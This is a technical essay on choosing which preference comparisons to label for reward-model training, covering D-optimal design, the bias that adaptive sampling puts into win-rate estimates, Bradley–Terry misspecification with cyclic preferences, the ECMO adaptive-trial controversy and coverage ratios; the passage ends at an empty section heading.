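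Near-ties can also be uninformative because of how people answer. In general, the information in a label is the square of the rate at which $p$ changes with the score difference, divided by $p(1-p)$. In the Bradley–Terry model that rate is itself $p(1-p)$, so the information simplifies to $p(1-p)$. But if annotators choose at random whenever two responses look about equally good, $p$ stays at 50% however the scores change within that range. The rate and the information are then both zero, but uncertainty sampling would still rank such a pair as the best one to label.

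One remedy is to look for pairs of responses on which models disagree. Suppose a team trains four reward models on the same labels. On one pair, all four predict a 50:50 split. On another, two predict 90:10 and two predict 10:90. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but a label can show which models are wrong only for the pair on which they disagree. Melikidze and colleagues measure uncertainty this way, as the spread of scores across a set of small networks that share one language model.

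The information gained from a comparison also depends on who labels it. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each annotator has a reliability parameter that multiplies the score differences. If one annotator's parameter is half another's, a near-tie labelled by the less reliable annotator provides a quarter as much information.

### D-optimal design

If a team picks the 5,000 most uncertain pairs one by one, it may buy the same information many times over. D-optimal design chooses the set as a whole. It adds up the information matrices of the selected comparisons and maximises the logarithm of the sum's determinant:

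$$\max_{Q}\;\log\det\Big(\sum_{q\in Q} I(q)\Big)$$

A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible values for the feature weights. The team can approximate the best set greedily:

1. Start with a matrix $V$ that represents the information already collected.
2. For each candidate pair, calculate the difference $x$ between the two responses' features.
3. Select the pair with the largest $x^{\top}V^{-1}x$, which is the pair whose score difference is most uncertain given the comparisons selected so far.
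4. Add $xx^{\top}$ to $V$, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Updating $V$ prevents repetition, because a second pair with the same feature difference then adds less. This version leaves out $p(1-p)$, so it needs no labels.

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to compute the whole allocation before annotators start. It describes a case in which only one question in a long list provides any information about a certain feature. With 100 questions and 1,000 labels, uniform sampling would give that question about 10 labels, and D-optimal design would give it about 500. In clinical trial terms, the D-optimal allocation is fixed and unequal. It doesn't adapt to outcomes, and the team knows every propensity in advance.

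Whether it is also a good use of money depends on how often the feature matters. The criterion minimizes the worst prediction error over all the questions, so it may direct half the budget to something that 1% of users ask about. It also depends on the features. Liu and colleagues caution that these designs often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how accurate these approximations are for deep networks.

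Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the design with a form of Thompson sampling. Their algorithm randomly draws a plausible reward function, trains a policy to maximise it, and pairs that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's. It holds these pairs unlabelled until their potential information has grown by a fixed proportion. The greedy procedure then chooses which pairs to label, stopping early if the chosen pairs already provide as much information as labelling every pair once would. Annotators can label a batch in parallel, and the number of batches grows only logarithmically with the number of training steps.

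They tested this on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright, using preferences generated from the true reward function. Over ten runs, the version with optimal design performed best and needed far fewer labels than the versions without it. In the worst case, though, no method of this kind can greatly reduce the number of labels, since an earlier theoretical result shows that it must grow in proportion to the number of steps. The test was also an easy one for the theory because the simulated judge followed the Bradley–Terry model, which human annotators may not follow.

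### Does active selection beat random selection?

The largest reported savings come from simulations with a fixed list of items. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) gave 100 items hidden quality scores and simulated noisy comparisons between them. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, runs in rounds like a chess tournament, each time pairing the items with the highest $p(1-p)$. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a Bradley–Terry fit did better only after more than 17,500, so the saving was about 86%.

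Pair selection probably can't explain all of that. With scores as widely spread as in this simulation, $p(1-p)$ averages about 0.17 over random pairs and can't exceed 0.25 for any pair. By that measure, perfect selection would save about a third of the labels. The study also varied how it turned results into scores, which may account for much of the rest.

*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) used recorded comparisons of real language models to learn which model to use for which type of prompt. After a uniform warm-up, its rule samples pairs of models in proportion to the estimated $p(1-p)$. The rule keeps estimates of $p$ away from 0 and 1, so every pair retains some chance of selection.

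On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, the adaptive rule's choices agreed with almost 80% of recorded preferences after 100 labels, while uniform sampling did little better than guessing. The adaptive rule also did much better than uniform sampling on an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares models. These results describe the very start of learning, since pairing six models across eight categories gives 120 combinations, more than the number of labels.

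The advantage disappeared on newer data. Roy and colleagues took the five models with the most comparisons in a later release from the same site, and after 300 labels neither method was much better than guessing. They suggest that the top models have become too similar for broad categories to separate them. When models are similar, the rule also samples almost uniformly. If every pair splits people somewhere between 40:60 and 60:40, $p(1-p)$ only varies from 0.24 to 0.25. In simulations with known answers, other active rules, including double Thompson sampling, sometimes did worse than uniform sampling.

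When training a model, the results depend heavily on which pairs count as informative. Melikidze and colleagues generated responses with 30 open-weight models and had a large language model judge them. Their two new methods are designed to select pairs with a large quality gap. One draws two sets of plausible scores, as double Thompson sampling does, but pairs the highest-scoring response from one draw with the lowest-scoring from the other. Both methods beat random selection and the standard uncertainty-based rules, and matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. This fits the one-feature calculation above, in which a 92:8 pair was more informative than a near-tie.

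*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and that each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The experiments used four models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained with online DPO, in which each batch of comparisons comes from the current policy. The active method first selected the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy. Reward models and GPT-5 models supplied the labels.

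Active selection did help in one fragile case, when Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless. Random selection lowered the model's average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 or 12.4 percentage points, depending on the judge, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The individual results behind the random-selection averages varied widely because some training runs collapsed. The extra computing time also matters less when people supply the labels, since a human comparison can cost far more than the computation needed to choose it.

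The difference between the two pools of responses probably explains much of this disagreement. Thirty models of very different ability produce many pairs that teach a reward model little, and a selection method can discard these. Pairs from one current policy are already relevant to the next update. If annotators split 70:30 on a typical on-policy pair, its $p(1-p)$ is 0.21, and replacing such pairs with 50:50 pairs would save at most 16% of the labels, even if near-ties were as informative as the formula implies.

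The benefit of active selection also depends on the kind of label. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), models that check the individual steps of a solution did clearly better when trained on 256,000 actively selected examples than on the same number of random ones. A reasoning step is usually right or wrong, so an example the model is uncertain about can still have a reliable label. With preferences, the model's uncertainty may mean that people have no clear preference. *ActiveDPO* (2025) makes the related point that active methods should all perform about equally on very noisy data. In its experiments, the most useful subset of data also differed between two models, so a selection rule that worked for one policy may not work for its successor.

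In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), training on only the difficult pairs often matched training on the full dataset. This need not contradict the case for large gaps, because the paper measures difficulty by the gap that the model assigns to the two responses, which can be small even when people see an obvious difference. Pairs where this happens are good to train on. The method also selects from data that already has labels, so it saves training time but not annotation.

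A team can test an active rule on its own data in a single round. It can assign each label at random to the active rule or to uniform sampling, train one reward model on each half, and compare the two models' accuracy on 1,000 fresh comparisons drawn uniformly. The standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points at most, so the team would be unlikely to miss an advantage of five points or more. If the active rule shows no advantage, the team has lost little, because the uniform half is an ordinary random sample.

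### The dispute over response-adaptive randomisation

Medical statisticians have argued about adaptive allocation for decades, and some reject it outright. Robertson and colleagues quote Proschan and Evans, who wrote in 2020 that it causes "numerous problems that more than offset any potential benefits". Proschan and Evans argue that it rules out most standard methods of analysis, which assume that assignments don't depend on earlier outcomes. They also point to long trials and epidemics, where patients' prospects may change while the allocation is changing. They cite the ECMO trial of the 1980s, in which only one baby received the conventional treatment.

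Thall's advice the same year was to "Just Say No". In simulations of two-arm trials with up to 200 patients, Thall and co-authors had found that Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of giving the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one. They also found that it had less power than equal randomisation.

Robertson and colleagues don't take a side on the method. They mainly reply that the critics mostly simulated Thompson sampling and closely related rules, then drew conclusions about adaptive allocation in general. They simulated 10,000 trials for each of several rules, with one treatment succeeding in 25% of patients and the other in 35%. The table shows the chance that the worse treatment received more patients than the better one by a margin of over 10% of the sample, and the average number of successes.

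| Rule | Wrong-way imbalance, 200 patients | Successes | Wrong-way imbalance, 654 patients | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 6.9% | 60 | 0.5% | 196 |
| Thompson sampling | 13.7% | 65 | 4.2% | 220 |
| Thall and Wathen, $c=1/2$ | 8.5% | 64 | 1.1% | 215 |
| Doubly adaptive biased coin | 0.3% | 61 | 0.0% | 199 |
| Always the better treatment | 0% | 70 | 0% | 229 |

The doubly adaptive biased coin adjusts patient assignment towards a target ratio, here about 54% on the better treatment. It almost never fails badly, but among 200 patients it produces only one more success than assigning treatments by coin toss. Thompson sampling produces five more on average, but with a real risk of settling on the wrong treatment. That risk is much lower with 654 patients, enough for equal randomisation to have 80% power.

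The loss of power also depends on the rule. To compare two success rates as precisely as possible, a trial should use Neyman allocation, which divides patients in proportion to how variable the outcomes are in each arm:

$$\text{share of arm 1}=\frac{s_1}{s_0+s_1}$$

Here $s_k$ is the standard deviation of one patient's outcome in arm $k$, which is the square root of the product of the arm's success and failure rates. The share equals one half only if outcomes in the two arms are equally variable, so equal randomisation isn't always the most powerful choice. But Neyman allocation doesn't account for patients' interests. If two treatments have success rates of 70% and 90%, it gives about 60% of patients the worse treatment.

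Robertson and colleagues accept more of the criticism about changes over time. They report simulations of 100 patients in which the control group's success rate rose by 24 percentage points during the trial. The false positive rate of a rule designed to benefit patients rose from 5% to almost 25%, while that of a more balanced rule stayed just above 5%.

They conclude that investigators should decide the trial's aim before choosing a rule for assigning patients. With two arms, treating the trial's own patients well usually conflicts with measuring the difference between treatments precisely. With several arms, a trial can sometimes do both better, because it stops assigning patients to treatments that are clearly doing worse. In three-arm simulations, one rule raised power by 2 to 4 percentage points over equal randomisation.

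### Which objections apply to preference labels

Much of the argument about two-arm trials does not apply when a team compares two models directly, because each label involves both models. The team has to decide how to allocate labels only when it has three or more models, tests each model separately against a baseline, or divides labels among categories of prompts.

In those cases the risk of backing the wrong arm does carry over. A team that uses Thompson sampling to choose among eight checkpoints may collect too few labels for the best one if its first few are unfavorable by chance. Labels cost less than patients, so the team can sample uniformly for longer at the start and then set a sampling floor, a minimum allocation probability for every arm. A floor also helps with Proschan and Evans's objection about analysis. Robertson and colleagues explain that standard tests remain valid in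 large samples if each arm's share settles at a value between 0 and 1, and that limiting the allocation probabilities can ensure this. In smaller samples the estimates may still be biased.

The objection about changes over time applies fully to feedback collection, because annotators, instructions and prompts can all change between rounds. The practical objections are much weaker. Robertson and colleagues knew of no British company that offered adaptive randomisation as a standard service, so a trial might have to pause and pay for every change in the ratio, whereas a labelling team can make the change by editing a line of code. A doctor who can guess the next assignment may also choose patients accordingly, but a labelling team can hide the models' names from annotators.

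Neyman allocation offers little to a team that only wants to measure win rates. When win rates are between 30% and 70%, the outcome of a single comparison has a standard deviation between 0.46 and 0.50, so the best allocation for estimating an overall win rate is very close to each category's share of real prompts. An adaptive rule would add complexity and save almost no comparisons.

The ethical argument depends on the patient horizon, which is Robertson and colleagues' term for everyone the trial's conclusions will affect, including its participants. For a rare childhood cancer, much of that group may be in the trial, which strengthens the case for favouring the treatment that is ahead. A developer choosing a model for 100 million people may test it on a few thousand, so accurate information matters far more than giving those few thousand slightly better answers. Participants' answers matter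 more when testing a specialised tool with 200 users, most of whom take part in the test.

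## How adaptive sampling biases estimates

An allocation rule that reacts to early labels can bias later estimates, even if every annotator is careful and nothing else changes between rounds. An arm that loses its first few comparisons by chance gets fewer labels afterwards, so its average has less chance to recover. This bias usually shrinks as labels accumulate. Misspecification is a separate source of bias. If the fitted model can't represent people's preferences, the allocation rule influences which approximation the fit produces, and collecting more labels doesn't help.

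### Unlucky arms

Suppose a team tests two checkpoints, A and B, against the same baseline, and each has a true win rate of 50%. The team collects one label for each. It then gives a third label to whichever checkpoint is ahead, tossing a coin if they are level. The first two labels can come out in four equally likely ways:

| First label for A | First label for B | Third label goes to | A's expected average |
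|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Loss | A | 0.75 |
| Loss | Win | B | 0 |
| Win | Win | A or B, by coin toss | 0.875 |
| Loss | Loss | A or B, by coin toss | 0.125 |

The mean of the last column is 0.4375, and by symmetry the mean estimate for B is the same. The team will underestimate both checkpoints' win rates by about 6 percentage points on average, although every label had an even chance of being a win.

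The bias arises because each run's average for A counts equally, regardless of how many labels it includes. In half of all runs, A gets one label and averages 25%. In the other half, it gets two labels and averages 62.5%. If 1,000 teams did this and pooled their labels for A, about 50% would be wins, because the two-label runs would contribute twice as many labels. If the teams averaged their percentages instead, they would get about 43.75%. A real team has only one run, so it can't correct the bias by pooling.

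Robertson and colleagues give a formula for this bias, which the statisticians Bowden and Trippa derived for trials without early stopping:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p_k]-p_k=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N_k,\hat p_k)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k]}$$

Here $p_k$ is the true win rate of arm $k$, $\hat p_k$ is the observed win rate and $N_k$ is the number of labels the arm receives. In the example, the covariance is about 0.094 and the average number of labels is 1.5, so the bias is −0.0625. The bias is negative whenever an arm tends to get more labels in runs where its observed win rate is higher.

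Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the expected average of every arm is at or below its true mean at any time fixed in advance, provided the sampling rule meets two conditions. The first, "Exploit", is that if the rule would choose an arm with a given average, it must also choose that arm when its average is higher and everything else, including its number of labels, is the same. The second, "independence of irrelevant options", is that when the rule passes over an arm, that arm's results must not affect which of the others it chooses. With just two arms, Exploit is enough. An arm's expected average equals its true mean only if its own results have no effect on how often the rule samples it.

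Many common rules meet these conditions, including Thompson sampling and the greedy rule, which always samples the arm with the highest average. In simulations with two arms and 8 or 16 samples in total, Nie, Tian and colleagues found biases of about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. A single label on an evenly matched pair has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a comparable bias in a win rate would be around 15 percentage points. With five arms and 100 samples, the estimates for at least three arms were below their true means in 59% to 74% of runs, depending on the rule.

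Feedback teams usually have many more labels than this. Say a team collects 100 labels for each of two equally good checkpoints, then gives 900 more to the leader. On average, the trailing checkpoint will look about 2.8 percentage points worse than it is, while the leader will look only 0.3 points better because the new labels dilute the leader's early luck. With 400 labels each in the first round, the trailing checkpoint's error would halve to 1.4 points.

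Robertson and colleagues report that the bias is often small for moderate rules and disappears in large samples if the number of observations on every arm keeps growing. The greedy rule can violate this condition because it may stop sampling an arm permanently. In simulations by Nie, Tian and colleagues, estimates under the greedy rule still had a bias of about −0.2 standard deviations after 1,000 samples. If a team stops labelling a checkpoint after ten comparisons, collecting 10,000 labels on the others can't improve that checkpoint's estimate.

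#### When the bias is positive

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) point out in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that the title of the 2017 paper is too general. They separate three decisions that can depend on the data: which arm to sample, when to stop, and which arm to report. Sampling promising arms more often biases their averages downward. Stopping sooner after good results biases them upward, as does reporting the arm that looks best.

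If a checkpoint's true win rate is 50% and a team stops labeling at its first win, the observed win rate will average 69%. When several decisions depend on the data, they can bias an estimate in opposite directions. Shin and colleagues proved that for lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best arm, the upward biases always outweigh the downward ones, so the observed average of the arm it reports is too high in expectation.

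Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, show that the sign of the bias can also reverse when an analysis includes only runs that meet some condition. In the three-label example, A's average is 0.4375 over all runs but 0.625 over those in which it received the third label. A team that reports only the checkpoint it kept testing is therefore likely to overestimate that checkpoint, even though its sampling rule has a negative bias for each checkpoint named in advance.

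Rules that target near-ties don't satisfy Exploit, because a higher average can lower a pair's chance of being sampled again. Suppose a team labels each pair of responses twice, then collects two more labels only if the first two disagree. If people's true preference is 70:30, the preferred response's observed share will average 74.2%. Labelling stops at 100% if that response wins the first two, while a 1–1 split leads to more labels, which pull the average towards 70%. For a response that wins 30% of the time, the observed share averages 25.8%. The rule exaggerates differences in both directions, so the team can't correct the bias by adding a constant to every win rate.

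### When the model can't fit the preferences

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, so it can't represent a cycle. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. A team collects 100 labels on each pair, and the results match these percentages exactly.

The best-fitting scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A wins 60 of its 100 comparisons with B and 40 of its 100 with C, for a total of 100 wins out of 200. B and C also win 100 out of 200 each, so all three get the same score, and the model predicts a 50:50 split for every pair. These predictions are wrong for every pair, but they don't favour any response.

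Now suppose the team never compares C with A. From the other two pairs, the model estimates that A scores higher than B by ln(60/40), about 0.41, and that B scores higher than C by the same amount. It therefore predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, when in fact people prefer C 60% of the time. The standard error of each gap falls from 0.20 with 100 labels per pair to 0.02 with 10,000, so more labels only make the team more confident in a ranking that it would not have found by sampling the pairs equally.

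The ranking changes gradually as the share of C–A labels changes:

| C–A labels, relative to each other pair | Score gap from A to B, and from B to C | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | A, B, C |
| One tenth | 0.30 | A, B, C |
| Half | 0.10 | A, B, C |
| Equal | 0 | All tied |
| Double | −0.08 | C, B, A |

An adaptive rule can by itself produce the situation in the first row. If a team starts by labeling A–B and B–C, the model predicts splits of 60:40 for those pairs and 69:31 for A–C. A rule that always labels the pair closest to 50:50 will keep returning to the first two pairs and never collect the A–C labels that would contradict the model. The greedy D-optimal procedure would instead choose A–C next, because the team knows least about that score difference.

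In the second row, a sampling floor guarantees C–A a tenth as many labels as each of the other pairs, but most of the distortion remains unless the team also weights the labels by their propensities.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in public rankings of language models. Ranking platforms often show voters more comparisons of closely ranked or newly added models. If preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, two platforms with identical voters but different sampling rules can arrive at different rankings, however many votes they collect. The paper defines its target as the best-fitting scores when every pair of models counts equally over a fixed population of prompts. A team could reasonably choose other weights, such as how often its users face each choice, as long as it fixes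 the estimand deliberately instead of leaving it to depend on the allocation rule.

More flexible models can represent cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model* (2026) splits the results into a part that fits a consistent ranking and a part made of local cycles. In the example, the whole pattern belongs to the second part. But no model, however flexible, could discover the cycle without C–A labels.

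Disagreement between annotators, like cycles, can make a single score fail. Suppose half of the annotators prefer the more detailed of two answers 70% of the time, while the other half prefer the shorter one 70% of the time. The reward model's input includes only the prompt and the responses, so its scores can't depend on which group an annotator belongs to. With equal numbers of labels from each group, it will give the two answers the same score. If the allocation rule sends 80% of comparisons to the first group, perhaps because that group's early labels were easier to predict, the detailed answer will win 62% of comparisons and score about 0.49 higher.

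Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, explain how adaptive sampling can bias estimates in experiments where a rule chooses an action after seeing some context, such as a prompt. If the model is right on average in every context, having more data from some contexts than others doesn't affect the estimate much. If its errors cancel out only across the whole population, changing the mix of contexts stops them from cancelling, and an unweighted fit then approaches a value that depends on the allocation rule.

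They also found that misspecification can make the rule unstable. With LinUCB, a standard algorithm that chooses the action with the highest plausible reward under a linear model, the allocation may never settle. In some of their examples, the allocations under rules of this kind oscillated or settled at different values on different runs. The estimates then need not follow a normal distribution, so ordinary confidence intervals can be wrong. Rules whose probabilities change smoothly with the estimated rewards were more stable.

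Model misspecification can distort estimates even if the sampling doesn't depend on any outcomes. A fixed D-optimal plan never samples an arm less because of unlucky early results, but its unequal allocation can still shift the fitted scores.

### Actively chosen training data

When a team trains a model on examples selected for being difficult, the training loss no longer represents the loss over the population. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, studied the effect of correcting this bias by giving more weight to examples that the selection rule was less likely to choose. They also reviewed 15 highly cited papers that used active learning with neural networks on images. Only two mentioned the bias, and neither addressed it.

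The correction clearly helped linear regression when the data did not follow a straight line. The active rule had picked many unusual points, which pulled the uncorrected line away from most of the data. With the weights, fitting to a few labelled points gave nearly the same line as fitting to the whole pool with every point labelled.

For neural networks, the correction made estimates of the loss more accurate but did not improve the trained models. Farquhar and colleagues trained image classifiers with about 80,000 parameters on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Classifiers trained with the correction performed about as well as those trained without it, or slightly worse.

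Part of the reason is that fitting a straight line better in one region makes it fit worse in another, so the weights determine where the errors fall. A neural network can often fit both regions. Farquhar and colleagues also point to overfitting, which makes the training loss too low, whereas selecting hard examples makes it too high. The two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one can make the model worse.

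*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation on a type of neural network that overfits less. If overfitting had been hiding the benefit of the correction, it should have improved these networks, but it made essentially no difference across 40 repetitions on standard regression datasets.

Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights reduce bias but add variance, because a few examples with large weights can dominate training. They also doubt that overfitting can cancel the selection bias, because the errors from variance and bias add up. Their explanation seems more convincing for their own results, although they offer it as a hypothesis and did not test it directly. Both papers agree that a better estimate of the loss need not produce a better neural network.

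There is less evidence from reward models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) weights old comparisons so that they better represent the current policy's responses. This made the reward model more accurate on those responses and led to a higher final reward, without new labels. Weighting can therefore help train a large model, but here it corrected for changes in the policy rather than the bias from choosing informative pairs. There doesn't seem to be a published test of the same correction on actively selected preference pairs.

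The results on image classifiers may not carry over fully to reward models, because a reward model has to give each response a single score. It may have billions of parameters with which to recognise different kinds of response, but no number of parameters will let it represent the cycle between A, B and C with single scores. A team that wants to use weights in training should therefore try both versions and compare the resulting policies on fresh, uniformly sampled prompts.

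There is much less doubt about correcting for selection bias when a team uses the labels only to evaluate a frozen model. The team isn't fitting anything to the labels, so no overfitting offsets the bias. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the correction in this case.

### The Bayesian objection

Some statisticians hold that the allocation rule is irrelevant once the data are in. In Bayesian analysis, a team starts with a prior distribution over the unknown win rates and updates it using the likelihood, the probability of the observed data for each possible set of win rates. With an adaptive rule, the likelihood is

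$$p(\text{data}\mid\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(a_t\mid \text{history},x_t)\;p(y_t\mid a_t,x_t,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown win rates, $x_t$ is the prompt, $a_t$ is the arm chosen and $y_t$ is the label. The propensity $\pi_t$ depends on earlier labels, but once those are known it doesn't depend on $\theta$. It therefore multiplies the likelihood by the same amount for every possible $\theta$ and cancels out of the posterior. Two teams with the same prior and the same labels will get the same posterior, even if one used Thompson sampling and the other chose arms by coin toss.

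Farquhar and colleagues recount that the physicist David MacKay dismissed the bias in active learning on these grounds in 1992. Proschan and Evans advise against response-adaptive randomisation, but they accept that Bayesian methods can analyse such trials without special adjustments.

The argument works well for unlucky arms. In the three-label example, a Bayesian team that starts by treating all win rates as equally likely would estimate A's win rate at one third after a single loss, compared with a raw average of zero. Over all runs, the team's estimates would average 0.490, much closer to the true 0.5 than the raw average's mean of 0.4375. Some of that accuracy comes from the prior, which is centred on the right answer. With a prior centred on 80%, the estimates would be too high.

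The frequentist calculation can still be right, because it measures something different. It fixes the true win rate at 50% and averages the estimates over repeated runs, whereas the Bayesian calculation uses the observed data to work out which win rates are plausible. If the prior describes the checkpoints that the team really tests, the Bayesian conclusions will be right on average across those checkpoints. A regulator who wants to know how often a procedure will give misleading results at a particular true win rate still has to consider the allocation rule.

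The objection fails if the model for the labels, $p(y_t\mid a_t,x_t,\theta)$, is wrong, because the posterior left after the cancellation is then wrong too. With the same people and the same prior, a Bayesian who fits Bradley–Terry scores to the cyclic preferences will become ever more certain that the gaps are 0.41 if the sampling rule omits C–A, but that they are zero if it samples all pairs equally. Robertson and colleagues similarly note that trends over time invalidate common Bayesian models as well as frequentist ones.

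A Bayesian could reply that the team should use a model with a separate win rate for each pair. Without any C–A labels, that model would return the prior for C–A, correctly showing that the team has learned nothing about the pair. But a reward model must predict comparisons nobody has made, which Bradley–Terry scores can do and a model with separate win rates can't.

The cancellation also requires the team to record everything that influenced the selection. Guo and Xu formally assume that, given the recorded history and context, the choice of arm is independent of the outcomes each arm would have produced. This assumption holds when a computer draws the next arm at random from recorded probabilities, but it may fail when a researcher picks prompts by eye.

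Suppose a new model wins 80% of comparisons on ordinary prompts and 40% on prompts with a hidden trap, and each kind makes up half of the traffic, so the model's true win rate is 60%. A researcher notices the traps and makes those prompts 80% of the sample sent to annotators, but records only that all the prompts concern coding. The observed win rate will be about 48%, and a Bayesian posterior computed from the recorded data will narrow around that figure as the sample grows. If the researcher had marked which prompts contained traps, the team could have estimated the two win rates separately and weighted them by their shares of traffic.

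Deleting labels can also bias estimates. Suppose a team removes a careless annotator's labels after round two, when those labels have already helped determine the comparisons for round three. The team can no longer tell from the remaining data why it sampled some pairs more often than others. It can exclude the labels from its quality estimates, but it should keep them in the record of how it chose later comparisons.

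## Neglected arms and the loss of coverage

An allocation rule can do worse than bias an arm's estimate. It can leave the arm with almost no data. The best-known example is a trial at the University of Michigan of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine oxygenates a baby's blood outside the body while the lungs recover. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, describe how they tested it on newborns who, by their estimate, had at least an 80% chance of dying on conventional treatment. They did not want to withhold ECMO from half of these infants, so they used a "randomized play-the-winner" rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn:

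1. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment.
2. For each infant, the statisticians draw a ball at random, assign that treatment and put the ball back.
3. If the infant survives, they add a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, they add a ball for the other one.
4. Once they have added ten balls of one kind, they stop randomising and give all later infants that treatment.

The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died, which left three ECMO balls and one conventional ball in the urn. The next eight draws were all ECMO, and all eight infants survived. Two more then received ECMO without randomisation and also survived.

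Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival". But the comparison group had only one infant, so their argument rested mainly on how many such infants had died in the past. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) recounts the objections. The infant on conventional treatment was the most severely ill in the study, and another hospital had just reported that all 15 of its infants with a similar condition had survived on a modified form of conventional treatment. A single death is also weak evidence about a survival rate. Even if 60% of infants survived on conventional treatment, the only one in the trial would have a 40% chance of dying.

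The rule produces imbalances like this fairly often. If every infant on ECMO lives and every infant on conventional treatment dies, the rule assigns an average of two of the first ten infants to conventional treatment, with a 36% chance of assigning one or none. Bartlett and colleagues later thought they should have started with two or three balls of each kind. Starting with three would have reduced that chance to 13%.

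Ware and colleagues at two Harvard hospitals decided that the evidence did not justify routine use of ECMO, and ran another trial. They randomised infants equally, in blocks of four, until four had died in one group, after which every infant would get the other treatment. Four of the ten infants given conventional treatment died, which triggered the switch to ECMO. The other six survived, compared with only 2 of 13 similar infants at these hospitals in 1982 and 1983, so past death rates were a poor substitute for a comparison group. Some colleagues still objected that the last 20 infants, who all received ECMO, had no comparison group.

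British doctors remained unsure about extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO). In the *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996), 55 hospitals enrolled 185 infants, and the organisers stopped the trial early because ECMO had a clear advantage.

| Trial | Deaths on ECMO | Deaths on conventional treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
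| Harvard, randomised phase | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Harvard, ECMO-only phase | 1 of 20 | none assigned |
| UK | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

Elbourne, Field and Mugford (2002), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, combined these trials with a small fourth trial and found that ECMO cut the risk of death by more than half. Nearly all the weight in the combined result came from the UK trial. Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, recall that the poor quality of the two early American trials had held back wider use of ECMO.

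The Michigan rule therefore picked the right treatment, but its results didn't convince doctors. It spared a few infants the worse treatment, but researchers assigned more than 100 infants to that treatment in later trials. The episode also damaged the reputation of adaptive allocation. According to Robertson and colleagues, researchers made little use of it in trials for the next 20 years.

### The coverage ratio

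In feedback collection, the neglected arm is often a kind of response that the data barely contain. The coverage ratio measures how serious this is for a particular policy:

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of responses in the data and $\pi$ is the target policy, which the team wants to train or evaluate. The maximum runs over all responses to all prompts that can occur. $C$ is 1 if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if the target policy can produce a response that the data can't contain.

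Suppose 99% of a dataset's responses are detailed and 1% are brief, while the target policy is brief half the time. The ratio is about 0.5 for detailed responses and 50 for brief ones, so $C$ is 50. The problem is worse for pairs, because two randomly drawn responses are both brief in only 1 of 10,000 comparisons. A dataset of 20,000 comparisons therefore contains about two such pairs. The target policy produces them a quarter of the time, which is 2,500 times as often.

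Suppose a reward model predicts 75% of choices between two detailed responses but does no better than chance when either response is brief. Its accuracy is 74.5% on held-out data, which looks good, but only 56% on pairs written by the target policy. The held-out test is sound, but almost none of its pairs include a brief response.

Optimisation makes the problem worse by favouring responses that score well by mistake. Suppose the starting model writes a response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1 point above everything else. The trained policy still writes that response less than once in 1,000 times when the penalty weight $\tau$ is 0.5, but 69% of the time when $\tau=0.1$, which gives a coverage ratio of about 6,900.

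*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives rough thresholds for interpreting an estimated ratio. Below 30, the data cover the target reasonably well. Between 30 and 100, a team should check the trained policy before deploying it, and above 100 it should collect more data or keep the policy closer to the one that produced the data. These thresholds are for reinforcement learning in general, and they depend on what the team counts as a response. If a policy makes each of 500 words 2% more likely, the ratio for the exact text is about 20,000, even if no reader would notice a difference. Comparing the shares of broader categories, such as brief responses or refusals, is more useful.

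The reward model can be right even when the ratio is high. If it has learned from medium-length responses that people prefer shorter ones, it may score brief responses correctly without having seen any. But it will score them too high if people like brevity only up to a point.

### Offline and online data

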